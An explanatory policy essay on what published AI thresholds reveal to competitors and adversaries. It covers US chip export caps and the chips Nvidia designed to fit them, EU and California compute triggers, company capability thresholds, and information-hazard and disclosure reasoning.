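# What published AI thresholds reveal to competitors and adversaries

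## Three kinds of AI threshold and who reads them

An AI threshold is a line set in advance by a government rule or company policy. Crossing it triggers a duty, a ban or a safeguard. For instance, a chip above a certain speed needs an export licence, and a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon needs stronger protection before its developer releases it. Most governments and companies that set thresholds publish them so that the people who must comply know where they are, which means competitors and adversaries can read them too.

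A US rule from November 2026 is an example. Chinese companies could not freely buy the best American AI chips, but they could rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that US export controls had not stopped data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on dual-use technology, narrowed that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

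"Significant" means anything above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H200 chips. BIS posted the full 132-page text online, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), so the Chinese companies it was aimed at, the companies renting them computing power, and the Chinese government could all look up the number.

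How much do competitors and adversaries learn from a published threshold, and how have they used what they learned? When a rule-maker keeps a threshold secret or vague to prevent this, does the gain in security justify the loss of accountability?

### The three families

Chip performance caps apply to hardware. Compute triggers are amounts of calculation used in training a model above which legal duties apply. Capability thresholds are descriptions of what a finished model can do, such as give meaningful help in making a biological weapon, at which a company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Safety frameworks are published policies that set out which capabilities a company tests for and what it does when a model has them.

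The main chip thresholds come from two BIS rules. The October 2023 rule, analysed by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, set the general control thresholds. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a more permissive one for China. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the European Union's compute trigger as in force and an American one, from a 2023 executive order, as revoked. California has since enacted its own trigger in Senate Bill 53. The company wording below comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

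| Threshold | Set by | Value | What it triggers | How public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chip control (2023) | BIS | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with performance density of 5.92 or more | Export licence for China and many other destinations | Exact value and method |
| China review line (January 2026) | BIS | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case review in place of a presumption of denial | Exact value and method; applications go to BIS |
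| Remote-access line (November 2026) | BIS | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | Licence for chips in data centres serving Chinese and other listed customers | Exact value; customers' usage is private |
| EU AI Act | European Union | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra obligations | Exact value; many models' totals are private |
| Senate Bill 53 | California | More than 10^26 operations | Duties on developers, including a published safety framework for large ones | Exact value; many models' totals are private |
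| "High" biological and chemical capability (wording of December 2025) | OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Safeguards before deployment | Wording public; deciding evidence only partly so |
| CBRN uplift level 1 (wording of December 2025) | Google DeepMind | Help to low- or medium-resourced actors that adds expected harm at severe scale | Mitigation measures | Wording public; deciding evidence only partly so |

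CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Companies revise their frameworks often, so the last two rows are examples and may not be the latest text. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025, and nine of them used capability thresholds. The dangers they most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

### TPP, performance density and FLOP

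AI chips can calculate with longer or shorter numbers, and they get through more operations per second with shorter ones. A raw count of operations would therefore flatter a chip that works at low precision. TPP corrects for this by multiplying speed by length:

TPP = trillions of dense operations per second × bit length of the operation

"Dense" excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for calculations in which the chip skips zeros. The exporter multiplies speed by bit length for every bit length the chip supports and, as CSET notes, takes the highest result. If a chip performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, both results are 16,000, so its TPP is 16,000. These are rounded figures for the H200, and dividing 12,000,000 by 16,000 gives the 750 chips mentioned above.

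The companion measure is:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area is the area of the logic dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the logic circuits) made with non-planar transistors, typically the 16-nanometre generation and later. It includes the memory caches on those dies but not separate memory stacks. With an applicable area of 800 square millimetres, the chip in the example has a density of 20, far above the 5.92 in the table. BIS needed this second number because, on CSET's reading, officials worried that buyers would assemble large clusters from weaker chips. Lowering the TPP threshold alone would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips that nobody wanted to control, whereas density separates new, efficient designs from old ones.

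Compute triggers use a different unit. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication, and training compute is the total number used to train a model. TPP describes how fast a machine can run; training compute describes how much work somebody has done with it. Outsiders usually estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

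Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens thus needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European trigger. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10^25 and cross it. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, in which case only the active ones count.)

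TPP can be converted to FLOP with some assumptions. At 16-bit precision, the American limit of 12,000,000 TPP is a peak speed of 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If a training run achieves 40% of that peak, a Chinese tenant renting the full amount would need a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. Training at 8-bit precision could roughly halve that time.

None of these units measures danger directly. Ansari argues that training compute is a useful pre-screen but a poor stand-alone rule, because a developer can also increase a model's capability after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability takes 10^26 training FLOP when the model answers in one pass, but perhaps 10^24 when it answers with repeated sampling. Capability thresholds avoid this loophole because they are based on what the model does.

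### Five things a rule-maker can publish or withhold

It is easy to talk about a threshold as simply public or secret. In practice there are five layers, and a rule-maker can make a separate choice about each:

- The line itself, such as 12,000,000 TPP or a sentence about helping novices.
- The reason for it, which is to say what the rule-maker fears.
- The test that decides which side of the line a chip, customer or model falls on.
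- The result of that test in a particular case.
- The safeguard that follows, including how it works.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its threshold in the November rule and explained that it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models. The uses it named include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and disinformation. Much of the test for applying the threshold is also public. Morrison Foerster describes how an operator must add up the computing power across "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. What a given Chinese customer rents is known only to the operator, the customer and, if somebody applies for a licence, the government.

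The January rule separates the layers more sharply. Anyone can read the rule, including its performance threshold, in the Federal Register. But an exporter who wants case-by-case review must give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the number of units it has shipped in the United States, the chip's specifications, and a list of remote users with ties to any of eight named places, including China, Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory must also check the chips before they are exported, though BIS lets it test a sample from each batch. A rival government reading the Federal Register would not learn who applied, for how many chips, or with which customers.

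Which information is valuable depends on the kind of threshold. For a chip cap, knowing the limit is almost the same as knowing the test, because anyone with a product's data sheet and die size can do the division. The formula for a compute trigger is well known, but many developers do not disclose the parameter and token counts it requires. A capability threshold is mostly words, so two laboratories could adopt the same sentence about "meaningful" help to novices and draw the line in quite different places, depending on which experiments they run and what score they treat as worrying. Details of those experiments and scores are therefore more useful than the published wording, both to someone checking up on the company and to someone hoping to get around the threshold.

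Companies differ on how much of that test to fix in advance. METR found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other companies. Microsoft defended qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. Senate Bill 53 now limits some of this choice by requiring large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. If a company publishes those tiers, a competitor can infer a rough upper limit on what the company believes its model can do.

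### The readers

Chip designers have the most direct use for an exact threshold, because its value and method of measurement define the best product they may still sell. After the 2022 controls, Nvidia legally designed chips for China around a limit on how fast chips exchange data. CSET notes that BIS dropped that limit a year later. Data-centre operators read thresholds for similar reasons. On the day the November rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to work out whether the government might count those sites as one, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary compliance advice, but an operator would need the same information to stay just below the threshold.

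A competing AI company would like to learn from a rival's framework what the rival expects its next models to be able to do, which dangers it spends money testing for, and what would make it delay a release. Most of that is strategy, and a capability threshold gives only hints of it.

Rival states want to know what the rule-maker fears and what it will allow, and the November rule reveals a fair amount of both. It exempts the recommender systems used by online shops and social media companies, so Beijing now has written confirmation that Washington does not regard them as the same sort of threat. BIS also disclosed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that a fellow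 at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures the day after the release, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Such a general warning shows that Beijing was paying attention, but not that it learned anything from the number itself.

Malicious users of AI models want to know where refusals and monitoring begin and which routes to harm a company has overlooked. They can get a broad idea of where refusals and monitoring begin from OpenAI's "High" threshold, which covers help to novices with known biological and chemical threats. The threshold gives no instructions for causing harm, and a list of the actual test questions would be far more useful to them.

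Investors and lenders read thresholds for what they imply about future revenue. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, that banks had paused related loans, and that Nvidia had told manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. These reactions cannot all be attributed to the 12,000,000 figure. The same rule separately required licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the size of the data centre, and Congress was investigating chip smuggling at the time. The reports about Chinese tenants do relate to the remote-access control, but a lender could have been alarmed by that control without knowing the exact number.

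The public, including legislators, journalists and outside researchers, needs to know the thresholds to judge whether a rule-maker chose a sensible line and then kept to it. This matters more when the rule-maker acts before consulting. BIS issued the November rule as an "interim final rule", which took effect without prior notice and comment, and is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster singled out the 12,000,000 threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as points companies should consider commenting on.

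## What a reader can infer from a published line

Whoever sets a threshold usually knows things they do not publish, so the line they choose is evidence about what they know. People drew such inferences from published limits long before AI. In 1995 American companies could fairly easily export encryption software with 40-bit keys. (A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try.) The government proposed also allowing 64-bit keys if users left a copy of each key in escrow, where officials could get it. A White House official reportedly explained that the security agencies had insisted on the 64-bit limit in case escrow failed. *Re: Key Escrow Papers*, an email (Ellison, 1995), called this "an open declaration that NSA can break through 64-bit keys", referring to the National Security Agency, which intercepts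 foreign communications.

The official's explanation makes the most sense if the NSA could read 64-bit messages without escrow. But Ellison was guessing, and nobody in the exchange confirmed it. Someone reading an AI threshold is in much the same position.

### Four things a threshold can disclose

A published threshold can reveal which quantity the rule-maker thinks matters, the level at which it becomes concerned, and what it tolerates below that level. A revision to the threshold can also reveal what the rule-maker has learned since setting it.

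The quantity is the easiest of these to interpret. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Clark (2024) points out in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the order set the line at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Readers could infer, without access to classified assessments, that officials worried about biological models trained with a thousandth of the computing power.

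The level takes more work, because a number in FLOP means little until somebody converts it into something familiar. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, converted it into money. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Clark assumed that a training run achieves 40% of that. At this rate 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.5 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour costs $6.9 million. Clark added half again for bugs and failed runs, giving roughly $10 million for the European threshold and $104 million for the American one. Very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run by early 2024, but many had spent $10 million, probably including the French developer Mistral. Clark therefore predicted that the EU would end up regulating more companies than it expected. (The European Commission has put the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP higher, at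 tens of millions of euros.)

A threshold stated in words reveals much less about where the line is set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's concern about models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate science degrees, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. This shows which people Anthropic was worried about, but "significantly" is as vague as OpenAI's "meaningful". In the version assessed, only one of Anthropic's capability thresholds had a numerical definition. It concerned a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and Anthropic did not say how it would measure that.

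A threshold can also mark something other than danger. The EU uses 10^23 FLOP as well as 10^25, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the lower figure as the compute developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. It helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. A reader who mistook it for the EU's threshold for dangerous models would have a figure a hundred times too low.

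It is even harder to infer what a rule-maker tolerates below the line, though legislators occasionally explain this. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, defended its 10^26 threshold as a way to exclude models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024). The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP offers no such assurance, because the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

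Compute triggers are also poor evidence of how much risk a government will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts them with limits in older industries. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. These figures show how much risk the regulators accept. A compute trigger is only a first filter, so 10^25 FLOP doesn't correspond to any particular probability of disaster.

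Exemptions often reveal more than the threshold itself. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) reports that under the encryption controls of the 1990s, products made only for banking and money transactions could use keys of any length. A foreign reader could conclude that the US government was willing to give up some ability to read bank traffic, or that it had other ways of getting that information.

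A revised threshold does not reliably show what the regulator has learned, because different lessons can lead to the same revision. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study prepared for the European Commission's research centre, describes reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Reasons to raise it include society's improved defences against a capability and a shortage of staff to assess every model above the threshold. If the EU moved from 10^25 to 10^26, an outsider could not tell whether officials had become less worried about the models or lacked the staff to assess them.

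Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could update the threshold by linking it to the largest known training run, for instance by keeping it ten times lower. If "known" included figures that developers had reported in confidence, competitors could multiply each new threshold by ten to get the approximate size of the largest run.

### Why the signal is noisy

All of these inferences assume that the rule-maker chose the line because of what it believed about danger. Often it had other reasons.

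Ease of measurement is one reason to base a threshold on training compute. Erben and colleagues list four advantages of compute as a regulatory measure: it tracks capability, developers can estimate it before they deploy a model, outsiders can verify it, and it rises with cost, which directs the rules at the richest developers. Only the first has much to do with danger. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* (2025), a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports using compute "for now", partly because developers must track it anyway to work out their energy consumption. Lawmakers set a higher standard in *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the AI Act, which says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. But the computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted by ABC News, sees no clear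 scientific support for using compute in this way, and even supporters such as the physicist Anthony Aguirre defend it mainly as the best measure available.

Rounding makes it even harder to infer a rule-maker's estimate from a published threshold. The compute triggers discussed here are all powers of ten. A rule-maker that rounds to the nearest power could publish 10^25 when its estimate was anywhere between about 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25. The vetoed California bill had a second test, a training cost of at least $100 million, which is almost exactly Clark's price for 10^26 FLOP. The drafters may have carefully converted one figure into the other, or they may have just preferred round numbers for both.

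Rule-makers also look at what is already on the market. Governments sometimes set export caps around existing chips, and they seem to have done something similar with compute thresholds. Erben and colleagues think the EU probably chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. California's 10^26 line was above every publicly available model in September 2024, and Wiener presented this as a virtue. Much of the tenfold gap may reflect whether each legislature wanted to regulate models that people were already using, rather than how much each feared AI.

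Lobbying can also influence where a threshold is set. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher European threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The submission in the German lobby register proposes 10^26, as do Erben and colleagues, who argue that the current line would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and would stretch the regulator's capacity. A move to 10^26 would therefore fit the wishes of industry, two large governments and technical advisers, and would reveal little about what the Commission privately believes about danger.

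An unchanged threshold is also hard to interpret. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Officials may have left 10^25 in place because they had not got round to reviewing it, rather than because they had looked at the evidence again and found it still correct.

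A company can also be candid about its threshold and still reveal little, because even its best estimate today would be a guess. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive capability thresholds from expected harm. For cyberattacks, it arrives at a minimum threshold with important quantitative uncertainties. For biological weapons, the data are scarcer, and the method still needs expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack.

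Ellison's inference has the same weakness. The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, so it was at least partly negotiated. The National Research Council concluded that the controls were meant to slow the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products. A limit could serve both aims even if the NSA couldn't break everything below it. Ellison's guess was plausible because of the reason officials gave for the 64-bit limit, without which the number would have supported a much weaker conclusion.

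### A worked example

A simple example shows how much this noise matters. Suppose a rule-maker has a private estimate of the training compute at which models become dangerous, and a reader thinks the estimate is equally likely to be 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. The rule-maker publishes its estimate with probability 0.4. Otherwise it publishes the politically convenient 10^26, whatever its estimate.

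The reader then sees 10^26. This happens whenever the rule-maker chooses convenience, and also when it is candid and its estimate happens to be 10^26:

Probability of seeing 10^26 = 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.25) = 0.70

If the true estimate is 10^26, the rule-maker publishes 10^26 either way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, therefore gives:

Probability that the estimate is 10^26, having seen 10^26 = 0.25 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.36

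The reader's belief in 10^26 has risen from 25% to about 36%, and each of the other three values still has a probability of about 21%. Information theory measures this change in bits. One bit is the information provided by the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Identifying one of four equally likely values therefore takes two bits, and the reader has gained about 0.04 bits.

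Any other published number settles the matter, because in this model only a candid rule-maker would publish it.

| Published threshold | Chance of seeing it | Belief that it is the true estimate | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10% | 100% | 2 bits |
| 10^25 | 10% | 100% | 2 bits |
| 10^26 | 70% | about 36% | about 0.04 bits |
| 10^27 | 10% | 100% | 2 bits |

On average the reader gains about 0.63 bits, less than a third of the available information, and nearly all of it comes from the 30% of cases in which the number is inconvenient. A threshold is informative to the extent that its author had no other reason to choose it. A European move to 10^26 would therefore reveal very little, but a cut to 10^24, against the wishes of industry and two large member states, would suggest that the Commission had learned something alarming.

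The example's most important limit is that it assumes the reader knows which number is convenient. Suppose instead that the reader considers 10^25 and 10^26 equally likely to be the convenient number. Seeing 10^25 then raises belief in 10^25 only to about 44%, and the information gained falls from 2 bits to about 0.12. Outsiders rarely know a rule-maker's politics well enough to avoid this problem.

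In the model, officials are also equally likely to be candid whatever their estimate. In reality, those who privately put the danger at 10^24 would probably object more strongly to publishing 10^26 than those who put it at 10^27, so even the convenient number would be some evidence against the lowest estimate. And the reader learns only what the rule-maker believes, which may be wrong.

Finally, bits measure how much a belief changes, not how useful the information is. A chip smuggler could gain more from a fraction of a bit about where inspectors will look than from two bits about a regulator's private opinion.

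### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a vocabulary for the harm that such disclosures can do. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Part of the typology sorts hazards by how the information travels, and four of those types fit thresholds:

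- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. Knowing that a fission bomb is possible may be enough for a capable team to start work.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out something potent, even if it is already public.
- A signalling hazard comes from words or actions that indirectly reveal a hidden quality of whoever produced them.

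The thresholds themselves are almost never data hazards, because nobody can build anything with the figure 10^25. But the material behind a capability threshold could be, since a set of test questions about weapons, with correct answers, could contain the kind of data Bostrom had in mind.

Idea and attention hazards are more plausible. Bostrom argues that an adversary must search through a vast number of possible ways to do harm, and that defenders shorten the search when they publicly concentrate on their worst vulnerabilities. For example, a hostile group could have inferred from the 10^23 line for biological models that training a fairly small model on sequence data was worth considering. Scientists had discussed biological misuse of AI before the order, but the order showed that a government took it seriously.

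Bostrom's idea of signalling fits thresholds best, though his own examples are mostly about reputation, such as people who give to charity to look generous. Ellison treated an encryption limit as a signal of the NSA's code-breaking ability. Similarly, a competitor might treat a new capability threshold as a sign that a company expects its next model to come close to it.

Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effect. An enemy hazard strengthens someone who may want to hurt the discloser, while a competitiveness hazard strengthens a rival who intends no harm. One published threshold can create both hazards, which call for different remedies. A company's fear of losing a commercial lead is a weaker argument for secrecy than a government's fear of helping a weapons programme, though the company and the government may both call the information "sensitive".

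None of this justifies secrecy. Bostrom lists ways information can cause harm but does not estimate how common or serious they are, and he holds that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. Suppressing an idea can backfire, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable. Policies that restrict information have also often served special interests. Almost any published sentence about a dangerous technology is an attention hazard to some degree, so calling it one is not enough to decide whether to publish it.

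### The counterfactual test

Research on when scientists should withhold their results is a better guide. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that the harm from publishing depends on whether a would-be attacker would have acquired the knowledge anyway, for example by working it out or hearing it from others ("counterfactual possession"), and whether the attacker can absorb and apply it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without large investments and further expertise.

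For thresholds, this means checking what the reader learned that was not already available from products, papers or leaks, and whether the reader could act on it.

The encryption limits show how the answers can differ within a single policy. By September 1995 somebody outside the NSA had already announced breaking a 40-bit key, so a foreign government learned nothing by inferring that the NSA could do it. A 64-bit key has about 17 million times as many possible values. If Ellison was right about 64-bit keys, the officials had disclosed something no one had publicly demonstrated, and a foreign government could have responded by using longer keys.

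By this test, publication often reveals less about AI companies than it seems to. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, says that developers may regard the planned compute and dates of a training run as commercially sensitive, because competitors could infer costs, performance and release dates. But the largest computing clusters are increasingly hard to hide, and satellite images can often show where they get their power. A well-informed competitor would therefore learn less than the public from an official notice that a company was about to cross a compute trigger. An exact figure or date could still help the competitor if it came early enough for the competitor to change its plans.

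Readers differ just as much in their ability to act on what they learn. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that a publication most benefits people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A state weapons laboratory does not need a company's framework to learn which pathogens are dangerous, and a novice can do little with the framework's wording. The most worrying reader is somewhere in between, perhaps a trained biologist without institutional support who wants to know which requests will set off an alarm. Shevlane and Dafoe note that an attacker can sometimes use knowledge of a detection system to avoid it.

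Shevlane and Dafoe also don't accept "somebody else will soon publish the same thing" as a reason to publish, since everyone in a field could use that excuse. They would have researchers ask which decision they want the whole field to adopt. Under this rule, a company cannot justify revealing its test scores by pointing to a rival that is about to reveal similar ones, but it can point to what outsiders could measure by using its model.

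To assess the benefits of publishing, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders, too, would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A rival state may have the satellites, engineers and spies to reconstruct an unpublished threshold, while a journalist or a legislator's assistant usually has only the published text. Secrecy can therefore keep more from the public than from the adversary.

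## Export-control performance caps and the chips designed to fit them

Chips offer the clearest record of how companies respond to a published threshold, because the rules are dated, manufacturers advertise their chips' speeds, and anyone can calculate how close a chip comes to a limit. Four US rules between October 2022 and November 2026 set the most important limits, and Nvidia made new chips for China after each of the first two.

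### October 2022: two conditions at once

The first rule required a licence only for chips that met two conditions. A chip had to score at least 4,800 on a measure that, as CSET notes, was almost identical to today's TPP. Its interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, also had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). This bandwidth matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly pass partial results to one another, and they spend time waiting if the links are slow.

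By including interconnect, BIS disclosed that it was worried about large clusters as well as individual chips. The limits also closely matched the specifications of Nvidia's A100, the company's leading data-centre chip from 2020. The A100 performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, and its link to other chips runs at exactly 600 GB/s. Officials seem to have started with the A100 as their target and set both limits just low enough to catch it.

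The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change its chips to avoid just one. The A800 was an A100 with its interconnect cut to 400 GB/s. The H800 was an H100, the A100's successor, with its interconnect cut from 900 GB/s to 400. TechSpot's *Nvidia RTX 4090 looks to have escaped China ban* says Nvidia created both for the Chinese market to meet the rule's requirements. Both kept the full processing speed that BIS was measuring. The H800 had a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 limit, and Nvidia could still sell it in China without a licence.

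Knowing that the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds was more useful than knowing either number. If BIS had controlled every data-centre chip above 4,800 regardless of interconnect, as it did a year later, the A800 and H800 would both have needed licences. Nvidia acted legally, and without any special ingenuity, by making the cheapest change that would keep its chips outside the rule.

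### October 2023: an admission and a new measure

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the limits, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it had learned of additional chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. BIS attributed the rule's new findings to open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community. The passage doesn't name the chips, but CSET connects it with the designs that companies such as Nvidia had made to fit below the 2022 limits.

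This was frank for a government publication, but it probably taught Chinese engineers very little. Those who had used the A800 and H800 already knew how well the chips trained models, probably better than BIS did. American legislators and journalists learned more, because they now had an official statement that the first control had left a serious gap.

The revised rule dropped the interconnect limit. DIGITIMES points out that the processing limit stayed at 4,800, so every A800 and H800 now exceeded it. BIS also added a performance density limit to catch groups of smaller chips.

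A density limit catches chips that have been split to get under the TPP limit. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a die of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. If it were cut into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 limit. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19.4, far above the 5.92 limit. CSET adds that exporters must calculate both figures for the whole circuit board, so a manufacturer cannot put four small chips on one board and count them separately.

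The density limit of 5.92 may be based on the size of an H100. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a density of 5.92 has an area of 811 square millimetres, almost the same as an H100's. The two limits nearly coincide for a chip that large, so the density limit only matters for smaller chips.

BIS created a second tier, below the main limits, for data-centre chips that a well-resourced buyer could still use to train large models. A chip fell into this tier if it had either a TPP of at least 2,400 but under 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but under 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but under 5.92. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping such chips to China, so that officials could assess the risk. Data-centre chips below this tier needed neither a licence nor a notification under these limits.

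Nvidia then prepared three more chips for China. Their specifications give these results:

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Limit it stays below | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 | 1.9% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 294 | 5.25 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |

Three Nvidia chips each fall just below a different limit, which is a clear case of bunching. One such chip could be a coincidence, but three are very hard to explain unless Nvidia designed them to fit the limits.

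The H20 was the most powerful of the three. It performs 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368 (296 × 8). Its large die also kept it out of the notification tier, because at the same speed on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, its density would have reached 3.2. Nvidia used the full-sized H100 design with much of its computing capacity disabled. (CSET notes that manufacturers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging.) BIS had introduced the density measure to catch efficient chips, but it also gave Nvidia a reason to use die area inefficiently.

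Nvidia could also have roughly doubled the H20's speed on the same die and stayed within the notification tier, with a TPP just under 4,800 and a density just under 5.9. But it would have had to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping, and CSET observed that nobody outside BIS knew what standard the agency would apply to China-bound chips in this tier. Nvidia seems to have given up about half the chip's possible performance to be certain of the rule, though it may have had other reasons, such as a fear that the next revision would restrict the fastest permitted chip first.

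The United States lost little on TPP, the quantity BIS had chosen, by letting Nvidia see the new limits. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, a far bigger reduction than the H800's. The loss was in the quantities BIS had left out. The H20 has the full 900 GB/s of interconnect, more than twice what the H800 had, and reads from its memory at 4,000 GB/s, against 3,350 GB/s for the H100. Memory bandwidth is especially important for running a finished model, because the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters as it produces each token. The H20 was therefore rather good for running models, although it was weak for training.

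The rule's wording is consistent with this gap. BIS referred to chips "for AI training" in the heading of its explanation of the new limits, and repeatedly mentioned training when describing the danger. A designer could conclude that in 2023 Washington was much less concerned about the computing needed to run models than about the computing needed to train them. That concern grew later, and in April 2025 the government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 through a private letter.

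### Advance notice

A published effective date can help a buyer as much as a published performance cap. When companies asked for more time to prepare for new rules, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese users time to acquire key manufacturing equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It chose a 30-day delay for most of the 2023 changes, but TechSpot reported that the government then brought new restrictions into force early.

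This problem is separate from disclosing the limit itself, because BIS can publish an exact limit on the day it takes effect and the text will be as clear to exporters as it would have been a month earlier. DIGITIMES notes that BIS issued the 2022 and 2023 controls as interim final rules, as it later did with the November 2026 rule. Moving that fast gives companies less time to adapt, and the public can object only after the rule is in force.

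### January 2026: a limit drawn around existing products

The January 2026 rule set limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth for case-by-case review and named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as example chips.

The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, both roughly a quarter below the limits. The MI325X is much closer to the limits. It performs about 1,307 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a percent below the 21,000 limit. Its memory bandwidth is about 6,000 GB/s.

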